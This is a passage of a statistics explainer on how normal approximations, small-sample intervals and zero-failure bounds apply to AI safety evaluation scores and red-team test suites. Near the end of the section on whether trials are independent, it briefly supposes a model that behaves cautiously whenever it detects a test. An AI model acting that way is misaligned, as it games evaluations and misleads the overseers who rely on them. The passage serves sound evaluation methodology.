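Lindeberg's proof shows where his condition comes from. His method, now known as the "replacement trick", is a standard tool in probability theory, according to *Lindeberg's method for moderate deviations and random summation* (2017). *A Short and Elementary Proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (Chin, 2021) gives a version that needs little more than Taylor's theorem.

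We scale the terms so that s = 1. For each Yᵢ, we introduce an independent normal quantity Zᵢ with the same mean and variance. The sum of the Zᵢ is exactly normal. We then replace Y₁ with Z₁, Y₂ with Z₂, and so on until only normal terms remain. If these replacements together barely change the distribution of the sum, the original sum must have been close to normal.

To measure the change, take a smooth function f of the sum. At each replacement, let S be the sum of all the other terms. By Taylor's theorem,

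f(S + Yᵢ) = f(S) + f′(S)Yᵢ + ½f″(S)Yᵢ² + remainder

The same expansion holds with Zᵢ in place of Yᵢ. Because Yᵢ and Zᵢ have the same mean and variance and S is independent of both, every term except the remainder has the same average in both expansions.

When |Yᵢ| is below a small distance δ, the second derivative f″ hardly changes over that distance, so the remainder is at most a tiny multiple of Yᵢ². When |Yᵢ| is above δ, the remainder can be as large as a fixed multiple of Yᵢ². Over all the replacements, deviations below δ contribute at most a tiny multiple of the total variance, which is 1, and those above δ contribute at most a fixed multiple of the left side of Lindeberg's condition, which tends to 0. The remainders for the normal replacements also tend to 0, because none of those replacements has a large variance.

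This proves that the average of f approaches the average it would have under the normal distribution. To get a result about probabilities, Chin places the function that is 1 up to x and 0 beyond x between two smooth functions that differ only near x.

For identically distributed terms with a finite third moment, each replacement changes the average of f by an amount of order n^(−3/2). There are n replacements, so the total change is of order 1/√n. This suggests that halving the error takes about four times as many items.

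### Two sums that do not become normal

Toss a fair coin to choose each sign in

± 1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8 ± 1/16 ± …

The total is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, which follows from a result in *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions* (Varjú, 2016), a survey of random sums of this type. The first coin determines whether the total is positive or negative, the next determines which half of that range it falls in, and each later coin halves the range again.

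The variances are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 1/3. The first term therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the variance, however many terms are included. The standard deviation is 0.577, so the whole distribution lies within 1.73 standard deviations of zero. The normal curve's "95%" interval of ± 1.96 standard deviations is a poor one here because it contains the entire distribution.

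Whether the total is close to normal depends on how quickly the weights shrink. With weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, each term outweighs all the later ones combined, and the total falls on a Cantor set, which is full of gaps. If each weight is 99% of the previous one, the first term contributes only 2% of the variance, and the total is close to normal.

A sum can also fail to become normal even when every term is negligible. Suppose there are n independent events, each with probability c/n. Each event contributes 1/n of the variance of the number that occur, and this share tends to zero as n grows. The expected count stays at c, and the distribution of the count tends to a *Poisson distribution*, the usual model for the number of rare events. *Lecture 9*, from a set of graduate notes on probability, proves this by taking the limit of the count's characteristic function, a transform that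 determines its distribution.

With c = 3, the chance that no event occurs is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which tends to e⁻³, or about 5%, as n grows. A normal curve with the same mean and variance puts about 4% of its probability below zero, even though a count can't be negative.

Lindeberg's condition fails here. When one of the events occurs, the count moves by almost 1. The count's standard deviation is about √3, or 1.73, so each jump is about 0.58 standard deviations however large n is. For ε = 0.5, nearly all of the variance comes from such jumps, so the left side of the condition tends to 1 instead of 0.

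The total number of rare independent events that occur can still be close to normal if the expected number keeps growing. Goldstein's example is the number of cycles in a random permutation, meaning the number of closed loops formed when each of n objects points to the object that takes its place. This number has the same distribution as the number of events that occur among n independent events with probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/n. The later events are very rare, but the variance of the total grows like the logarithm of n, so the total approaches a normal distribution. It does so slowly, because the variance is only about 13 for a million objects.

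The same reasoning applies to safety tests with few failures. A test with 3,000 items and a true failure rate of 0.1% produces three failures on average, so the number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution rather than a normal one, despite the large number of items. How close the count is to normal depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of items. In the five-test example, the evaluators expect 20 failures on the refusal test and four on the agent test, so the refusal count should be closer to normal. The common rule that 30 observations are enough does not follow from the theorem.

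### Variance shares in the five-test example

The table shows how much of the composite's variance comes from each test and how much comes from a single item. The last column shows how much the composite changes when one item passes instead of failing, in standard errors of the composite.

| Test | Items | Share of variance | Share per item | Effect of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct in agent tasks | 40 | 58.3% | 1.5% | 0.40 |
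| Jailbreak resistance | 200 | 20.7% | 0.10% | 0.08 |
| Answering benign requests | 300 | 11.0% | 0.04% | 0.05 |
| Truthfulness | 800 | 6.8% | 0.009% | 0.02 |
| Harmful-request refusal | 400 | 3.1% | 0.008% | 0.04 |

Evaluators should apply the conditions to the independent draws instead of the five test scores. The agent test supplies more than half of the variance, so negligibility would fail if the scores were the terms of the sum. But the agent test's score is an average of 40 independent results, each of which supplies at most about 1.5% of the variance. A dominant component does no harm if its own error is close to normal. If the agent test had 4,000 tasks instead of 40, and a weight large enough to still supply 58% of the variance, the composite would be much closer to normal.

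Goldstein's reformulation of the Lindeberg condition gives another way to judge the example. In it, we choose one item at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance, and replace its result with a number drawn uniformly between a fail and a pass. Goldstein's theorem implies that the composite is nearly normal if such replacements barely move it. In the example, the chosen item is an agent task 58% of the time, and replacing its result can move the composite by up to 0.40 standard errors, which is small but not negligible.

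An evaluator can count items as separate draws only if they are independent. If the 40 agent tasks came from four software repositories and all the tasks in a repository passed or failed together, there would be four draws, and each would account for about 23% of the composite's variance.

The number of items can also be misleading when the questions are fixed. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 390 of 400 questions and passes each of the other ten half the time. Those ten questions each contribute 10% of the variance in its score, so the score is only as close to normal as it would be on a test of those ten questions alone.

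### Why the number of tests is not enough

The central limit theorem doesn't guarantee that a composite of five or ten tests is roughly normal, because so few terms can't all contribute a negligible share of the variance. With five tests, at least one must supply 20% or more of the variance, and with ten, at least one must supply 10% or more.

The number of tests depends partly on how the evaluators group the questions. They could report the 800 truthfulness questions as eight tests of 100 questions, each with a weight of 1/40. The composite would then have 12 components instead of five, but its value and error would be the same. Even a single test can have a nearly normal error if it has thousands of independent items and plenty of both passes and failures.

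A sum of only five independent measurements can be close to normal if their distributions have a suitable shape. For example, the sum of five independent quantities, each uniform on the same interval, has 2.4% of its probability beyond 1.96 standard deviations on each side, close to the 2.5% for a normal distribution. The sum is this close partly because uniform distributions are symmetric and bounded. Test scores near the top of their scale are usually skewed. *Skewness* is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the longer tail is towards low values. Averaging reduces skewness slowly. Averaging five independent scores with equal skewness and equal variance divides the skewness by √5, or about 2.2, and averaging ten divides it by about 3.2.

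Averaging may do little to bring a composite score close to normal. For example, if a model has a true pass rate of 0.99 on five tests with 40 items each, it would pass all 200 items in about 13% of repetitions. Its composite would be exactly 1 in those repetitions, so the distribution of composites would be far from normal.

### The Berry–Esseen bound

The theorems so far describe a limit, and evaluators need to know how large the error can be for the sum they have. Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen answered this in the early 1940s. For independent terms with mean zero and finite third moments, their bound is

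|P((Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/s ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C × L for every x

Here L is the ratio from Lyapunov's condition and C is a constant that works for all distributions. Shevtsova (2013), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, proved that C can be as low as 0.5583 in general and 0.4690 when the terms are identically distributed.

For a pass-or-fail item with pass probability p, the average of |X − p|³ is p(1 − p)(p² + (1 − p)²). The five tests have equal weights, which cancel, so

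L = [Σ p(1 − p)(p² + (1 − p)²)/n²] / [Σ p(1 − p)/n]^(3/2)

where the sums run over the five tests and n is the number of items in each. The numerator is 0.0000504 and the denominator is 0.000239, which gives L ≈ 0.21. The bound is 0.5583 × 0.21, or about 0.12. The agent test supplies 92% of the numerator.

An error bound of 0.12 is far too weak to certify a tail of 2.5%, because it allows the true probability in that tail to be anywhere from 0 to about 14%. Across both ends of the interval, the bound guarantees coverage of only about 71%, even if the evaluators know the standard error exactly. To guarantee each tail to within half a percentage point, they would need about 550 times as many items in every test, which means 22,000 tasks in the agent test.

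A better constant wouldn't solve the problem. Esseen proved that C can't be below 0.4097, and with that value the bound for the example would still be 0.086. Mathematicians conjecture that the bound always holds with C = 0.4097 when the terms are identically distributed. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves this for every sample size above a threshold. That threshold has about 43 quadrillion digits, though the paper doesn't try to make it small, and the conjecture remains open in general.

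The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, because the bound has to hold even for the least favourable distribution and x. For identical terms in large samples, the least favourable distribution has two values, like a pass/fail test with a pass rate of about 42% or 58%. Most of its error arises because the score moves in steps while the normal curve is smooth. The error is also largest near the middle of the distribution, whereas an interval depends on the tails.

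Combining tests can reduce the effect of steps in a single test's score. The agent test's score moves in steps of 0.025, about half its standard error, and its distribution differs from the normal curve by as much as 0.13. In the composite, those steps shrink to 0.005. The other four tests together contribute a standard error of 0.008, which is enough to fill the gaps between the steps, so the remaining difference from the normal curve is mostly skewness.

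### How skewness shifts the tails

He and Cheng use a standard correction to the normal curve that accounts for skewness. If W is the composite's error divided by its standard error and γ is its skewness, then

P(W ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + (γ/6)(1 − x²)φ(x)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. Their expansion has another term for the size of the steps, which is negligible for this composite.

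In the five-test example, γ is about −0.20. Nearly all of it comes from the agent test, whose score has more room to fall than to rise because its pass rate is 0.90. At x = 0, the correction is −0.014, so the measured score exceeds the true score slightly more than half the time. The size of this correction is close to the largest error anywhere on the curve and about a ninth of the Berry–Esseen bound.

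The factor 1 − x² changes sign at one standard error from the centre, so the correction has the opposite sign in the tails. The chance that the measured score is more than 1.96 standard errors too low rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%, and the chance that it is that much too high falls from 2.5% to about 1.9%. These changes nearly cancel, so the total stays close to 5%.

Large overestimates are rarer than the normal curve predicts when they are measured against the true standard error, but evaluators have to estimate the standard error from the same results as the score. When the model passes more agent tasks than expected by chance, its observed pass rate moves closer to 1 and p(1 − p) shrinks, so the score is too high and the interval is too narrow. Suppose the model has the true pass rates in the example, but passes all 40 agent tasks and performs as expected on the other tests. Its composite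 is then 0.86 with an estimated standard error of 0.008, and the interval runs from 0.844 to 0.876, which excludes the true score of 0.84.

With the estimated standard error, the imbalance between the tails reverses. If we sum over the possible agent results and treat the other four tests as normal, the whole interval lies above the true score in about 5% of repetitions and below it in a little over 1%. The one-sided 95% lower limit, which the developer might use for the release decision, would exceed the true score about 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

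## Small tests and failures that were never observed

The normal interval for a pass rate works badly when a model fails only a few items, which is what evaluators hope to see on a safety test. If a model passes k of n items, its observed pass rate is p̂ = k/n and the 95% normal interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If the invented model passed 39 of its 40 agent tasks, the formula would give an interval from 0.927 to 1.023, although no pass rate can exceed 1. The upper limit exceeds 1 on any test with at least 14 items when the model fails one, two or three of them. If the model passed all 40 tasks, p̂(1 − p̂) would be zero and the interval would run from 1 to 1, as if the evaluators had proved that the model never fails.

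The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem. If all the observed results are passes, every artificial sample scores 1 and the interval has no width. A model with a true pass rate of 0.99 passes all 40 tasks in 67% of repetitions, and both methods miss the true rate in all of those repetitions. The "95%" normal interval therefore covers the true rate in only 33% of repetitions.

Both failures occur on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for models tested on 20 tool-use questions and on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. Some of the intervals based on the normal distribution extended past the range of possible scores, and others had zero width.

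### Simulated tests of 3 to 100 items

In 2024, Miller recommended standard errors based on the normal distribution for any test with finite-variance scores and "a large number of questions". He didn't say how many questions are enough for the normal distribution to be a good approximation. He suggested at least 1,000 questions for new tests, but for a different reason. Under his assumptions, evaluators need 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

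Bowyer and colleagues simulated much smaller tests. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained it only about 92.5% of the time.

That average includes many middling pass rates, where the normal interval works fairly well. Its coverage is worse for a model that passes most items. With a true pass rate of 0.95 and 100 items, summing the binomial probabilities gives 87.7% coverage.

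The team also simulated tests in which groups of questions share a source, such as a reading passage, and the model's pass rate varies between sources. On small tests, neither the plain normal interval nor the one with Miller's clustered standard errors, which allow for shared sources, had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own pass rate did well at every size they tried.

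When two models answered separate sets of questions, normal intervals for the difference in their pass rates also fell far short of 95% coverage on small tests. Fisher's exact test, a standard alternative, was too conservative. When both models answered the same questions, the Bayesian methods again did best.

The statistical method can affect whether a difference looks real. Suppose one model passes 36 of 40 agent tasks and another passes all 40 tasks in a separate set. The 95% normal interval for the difference runs from 0.007 to 0.193, so the second model appears better. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gives a 97.3% probability that the second model is better, but its 95% interval just includes zero.

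Miller and Bowyer's team both accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of independent items. Both also recommend accounting for questions that share a source, and comparing two models question by question when they have answered the same questions. Neither favours the bootstrap for a plain average, and Bowyer's team found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using them for tests with fewer than 100 items.

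Bowyer and colleagues argue that better methods than the normal interval are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large tests, so they don't name a test size above which the normal interval becomes safe. This seems right for a plain pass rate, since the alternatives take one line of code. More complicated comparisons need more care. For example, Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method designed for small paired tests gets worse beyond about 125 items.

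### Three intervals that allow for unseen failures

The *Wilson interval* comes from a small change to the normal method. The normal interval estimates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is 1. Wilson's method instead asks of every possible true rate p whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself would imply:

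|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If the model passes every item, the lower end is n/(n + z²) and the upper end is 1.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the pass rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of passing k or more items. Its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of passing k or fewer. Computer programs usually find the ends from the *Beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval runs from

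B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

When k = n, the upper end is 1. The interval's coverage is at least 95% and usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the pass rate before the test, and uses the results to update it to a *posterior*. A uniform prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of k passes in n items is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has the shape of a Beta curve, so the posterior is

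Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1)

The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. This probability is different from coverage, but evaluators can check a credible interval's coverage too.

For the 40 agent tasks, the methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | 36 passed | 39 passed | 40 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.807 to 0.993 | 0.927 to 1.023 | 1 to 1 |
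| Wilson | 0.769 to 0.960 | 0.871 to 0.996 | 0.912 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.763 to 0.972 | 0.868 to 0.999 | 0.912 to 1 |
| Beta posterior | 0.769 to 0.959 | 0.871 to 0.994 | 0.914 to 0.999 |

The three alternatives nearly agree. A perfect result on 40 tasks is compatible with a true pass rate of about 0.91, or one failure in eleven tasks. If the true rate is 0.90, the normal interval contains it 91.4% of the time, the Wilson and Beta intervals 94.3%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval 97.0%.

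The simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) show a similar pattern across many sample sizes. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and the lowest was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 0.95. Clopper–Pearson coverage was almost always above 95%.

On tiny samples, Wilson's 95% interval can contain the true success rate well under 95% of the time. If an agent's true success rate is 0.94 and it makes three attempts, the interval contains that rate only when all three succeed, which happens 83% of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the interval for agents that operate a computer and describes its coverage as near 95% with as few as three attempts, which is too optimistic for success rates like this one.

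### An interval for the composite

If the invented model passes all 40 agent tasks and its other four scores stay the same, its composite is 0.86, with a normal interval from 0.844 to 0.876. This interval includes no allowance for error in the agent test.

Beta posteriors avoid this. The evaluators first write down one for each test:

| Test | Passed | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 380 of 400 | Beta(381, 21) |
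| Jailbreak resistance | 160 of 200 | Beta(161, 41) |
| Truthfulness | 560 of 800 | Beta(561, 241) |
| Safe conduct in agent tasks | 40 of 40 | Beta(41, 1) |
| Answering benign requests | 255 of 300 | Beta(256, 46) |

A program draws one pass rate at random from each posterior and averages the five. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, sorts the averages and reports the range that holds the middle 95%, about 0.834 to 0.871. The lower end is one percentage point below the normal interval's, and the agent test now accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

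The program can replace the average with a geometric mean or a minimum without a new formula. It can also count how many draws exceed a threshold. With the original 36 passes, about 87% of the draws would exceed the developer's threshold of 0.82. Drawing separately from the five posteriors assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

The prior also affects the result. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary pass and one failure to each test. This hardly changes a score from 800 questions, but it lowers the estimated pass rate for the agent test from 1 to 41/42, or 0.976. Across all five tests, it lowers the centre of the composite from 0.860 to 0.854. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a pass and half a failure, which would raise the lower limit for the agent test from 0.914 to 0.94. Because the agent test has no observed failures, much of what we can estimate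 about its failure rate depends on the prior.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a uniform prior on models it described poorly. They drew the true pass rates from narrow ranges near the top, middle or bottom of the scale but kept the uniform prior in the analysis. The credible intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

Their experiments cover single tests and pairs of models, but in a composite the effects of several priors add up. Five independent uniform priors give a composite of 0.86 or more a probability of only 0.14% before any testing. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 0.995 on each of five 40-item tests. It passes all 200 items in 37% of repetitions, and when it does, the method gives an interval of about 0.952 to 0.992, which excludes the true score. An evaluator with several small tests and nearly perfect results should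 therefore repeat the calculation with other priors.

### The rule of three

When a model never fails, a simple rule gives an upper limit for its failure rate. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 40 agent tasks it gives 7.5%. The exact value is 7.2%, so the lower limit for the pass rate is 0.928. The Clopper–Pearson limit is lower, at 0.912, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at that end. At 99% confidence, the same derivation gives a limit of about 4.6/n.

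Solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to bound a failure rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials, an evaluator needs 2,995 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a million, the evaluator needs 2,995,731. If one failure occurs, the one-in-a-thousand bound requires about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. Even that bound may not be low enough, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail at nearly a thousand of them.

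*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applied a zero-failure rule to programs written for robot tasks. The researchers accepted a program only if it succeeded in at least 95 of 100 trials and never aborted, for instance by dropping an object. Twelve programs reached the success rate, but the researchers rejected five of them because each had aborted one to four times. A program with a true abort rate of 1% would complete 100 trials without aborting 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would do so 5% of the time. One of the seven accepted programs later aborted when the researchers reused it.

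An upper limit is most useful when evaluators choose the acceptable rate in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) measured how often its evaluation method reported a signal when there was none. It found no false signals in 20 components, which gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, below the 20% chosen as acceptable beforehand. The paper notes that this does not show that the evaluator has no false positives.

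The actual failure rate can also be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug safety, where regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. A side effect that was absent from a trial of 300 patients would be assigned a frequency of up to 1%, even if it occurs in one patient in a million.

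### Which failure rates red-team tests can support

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the zero-failure formula to work out what a clean result on a set of harmful prompts can establish. AdvBench, one of the best-known sets, has 520 prompts. The last row of the table extends her calculation to one in a million:

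| True harm rate | Chance of no harmful output in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 2,995,731 |

Observing no failures on AdvBench bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur examined eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. She concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

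Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares a harm rate with one half as large by dividing the chance of a clean result under the higher rate by its chance under the lower one. For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this ratio is 0.07, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Assuming no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, Kaur finds that a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

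These numbers depend on which two rates are compared. Kaur's choice roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, because a rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. Her claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure also needs careful interpretation. At a harm rate of 1%, she finds that a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. But about five harmful outputs would be expected at that rate, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges.

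### Whether the trials are independent

Kaur's results assume approximately independent trials with the same harm rate. The bound on the average harm rate still holds if some prompts are more likely than others to produce harm, because the chance of observing no harm in any trial is then at most what it would be if every prompt had the average rate.

Dependence between prompts can make the bound far too low. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 520 prompts came from 20 templates with 26 prompts each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's quick correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean:

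1 + (26 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.5

This correction leaves about 149 effective prompts and raises the bound from 0.57% to 2.0%. Kaur warns that it is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate drawn from a Beta distribution. Here that model gives a bound of 1.2%. If all the prompts from a template succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 trials and the bound would be 13.9%.

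Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume that trials are independent, so they have the same weakness. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared Wilson intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of related trials. Across its four estimates of individual models, the median ratio of bootstrap to Wilson interval width was 4.1.

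Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. By Kaur's definition, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the model's last answer, has run one trial, because every attempt depends on the earlier ones. A second trial would require a fresh start with a different person or random seed.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same question. In its report on its model Claude 2, Anthropic says that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating prompts as trials gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the harm rate per response would be more useful because users receive responses. Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate that rate.

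A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

If a model behaves cautiously whenever it detects a test, its answers to that test share a cause, and adding more prompts won't make them independent. In that case, 100,000 clean answers may reveal little more than 100 would about how the model behaves elsewhere. Kaur says the most important open question about her results is whether adaptive attacks could get around these limits.

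## Measurement errors that are correlated

The standard error of 0.012 for the invented model's composite score assumes that all errors are independent, within each test and between tests. If errors tend to go in the same direction, averaging cancels less of the error and the true standard error is larger. In some cases the composite's error is also not normally distributed. The correlations here are between measurement errors, not between the scores of different models.

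### The variance of a weighted sum

Let σᵢ be the standard error of component i, wᵢ its weight, and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between the errors of components i and j. The composite's error is the weighted sum of the component errors eᵢ, and its variance is the average of that sum squared. Squaring the sum produces a term wᵢ²eᵢ² for each component and a term 2wᵢwⱼeᵢeⱼ for each pair. The average of eᵢ² is σᵢ², and the average of eᵢeⱼ, the *covariance*, is ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. This gives

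variance of the composite = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The first sum runs over the components and the second over all pairs of components. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero. Ten components form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so weak correlations can dominate the variance when there are many components.

If k components have equal weights, the same standard error σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula reduces to

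variance of the mean = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding components shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean as a multiple of σ:

| Components | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

If the measurement errors of any two components have a correlation of 0.5, ten components are about as informative as 1.8 components with independent errors. Adding more components can never provide more information than two independent ones would.

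In the five-test example, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of tests would raise the composite's standard error from 0.012 to 0.017. The 95% interval would widen from ± 0.024 to ± 0.033 and run from 0.807 to 0.873.

Negative correlations narrow the interval. If a grader counts hedged answers as refusals, it raises the score for refusing harmful requests and lowers the score for answering benign ones, so the two errors partly cancel. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 between the two tests' errors would lower the composite's standard error only from 0.0124 to 0.0121, because both tests are already fairly precise.

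A difference between two models is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, so positively correlated errors make the covariance term negative and lower the variance of the difference. Evaluators should therefore compare models question by question when both have answered the same questions. Miller gives an example in which each model's question scores have a variance of 1/12 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He says that pairing the questions reduces the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half. His estimate that 969 questions are needed to detect a three-point difference uses 1/9, and with 1/12 it falls to about 727.

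### A shared cause can produce two peaks

Suppose a grading service runs either a lenient or a strict version of its grader, with equal probability, and the evaluators don't know which. The lenient version raises every component score by 0.03, and the strict version lowers every score by the same amount. Each component also has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The shared shift then accounts for half of each component's error variance, so the errors in any two components have a correlation of 0.5.

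The error of a single component has one flat-topped peak centred on zero. When the evaluators average ten components, the independent part shrinks to 0.0095 but the shift remains 0.03. The error of the average therefore has two peaks, at −0.03 and +0.03, with almost no probability between them. Adding more components only narrows the peaks, so averaging moves the distribution away from the normal curve.

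The evaluators couldn't detect this shift from the scatter of their items, because it is the same for every item in one evaluation. They would calculate a standard error of 0.0095, and their 95% interval would contain the true score in only about 11% of repetitions. If they knew the correct standard deviation, 0.031, the 95% normal interval would contain the true score in more than 99.9% of repetitions. Neither interval has 95% coverage, because a normal distribution doesn't describe an error with two peaks.

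The distribution of the average depends on the distribution of the shared cause as well as on the correlation. If the grader's leniency followed a normal curve instead of having two states, the average would be normal, with the same standard deviation of 0.031. *Central Limit Theorem with Exchangeable Summands and Mixtures of Stable Laws* (2012) covers the general case, in which the terms' joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The limiting distributions of their sums are mixtures of those that independent terms can have. In the grader example, the mixture has one part for each state of the grader.

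A sum of uncorrelated terms can also fail to become normal. If you toss 46 fair coins and score each pair +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, any two of the 1,035 scores are independent, so the correlations are zero and the variance formula is exact. But the three scores from any three coins are not independent, because two of them determine the third. The total can't fall more than about 0.71 standard deviations below its mean, yet it exceeds the mean by more than 1.96 standard deviations in about 5% of repetitions, twice as often as a normal quantity would.

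*A counterexample to the central limit theorem for pairwise independent random variables* (2020) constructs sequences of pairwise independent terms, with almost any distribution, whose sum doesn't become normal. In *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem*, Raič (2025) proved that such sequences exist even when any three terms are independent, for every distribution with a finite, nonzero variance, including that of pass-or-fail results. These sequences are artificial, and an evaluator is unlikely to encounter one by accident. But they show that a table of correlations near zero can't prove that a composite is normal, although it can support the calculated standard error.

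### Dependence that still permits a normal limit

Many sums of dependent terms still become normal. The usual requirement is that each term depends strongly on only a few others. For example, suppose an agent carries out tasks one after another in the same workspace, and a mess left by one task affects only the next. Each result then depends on at most two neighbours, however long the sequence. Probabilists call a sequence *m-dependent* if terms more than m places apart are independent, so in this example m is 1.

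*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (Ross, 2011) explains a technique that Charles Stein devised for sums of dependent variables. It relies on a property that only the standard normal distribution has. If Z is standard normal, the average of f′(Z) equals the average of Zf(Z) for every suitable smooth function f. A sum W with mean 0 and variance 1 is therefore close to normal if the averages of f′(W) and Wf(W) are close for all such f.

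Suppose W is the sum of terms Xᵢ with mean zero, and let Wᵢ be what remains of W after removing Xᵢ and every term that depends on it. Since Xᵢ is independent of Wᵢ, the average of Xᵢf(Wᵢ) is zero. We can subtract it freely and then apply Taylor's theorem:

average of Wf(W) = Σ average of Xᵢ[f(W) − f(Wᵢ)] ≈ average of [Σ Xᵢ(W − Wᵢ)] f′(W)

The sum in the last brackets averages 1 because it collects the variances and covariances that make up the variance of W. If the groups of dependent terms are small and numerous, the sum also stays close to 1, which leaves the average of f′(W). The argument fails for the two-state grader because every term depends on every other, so Wᵢ contains no terms.

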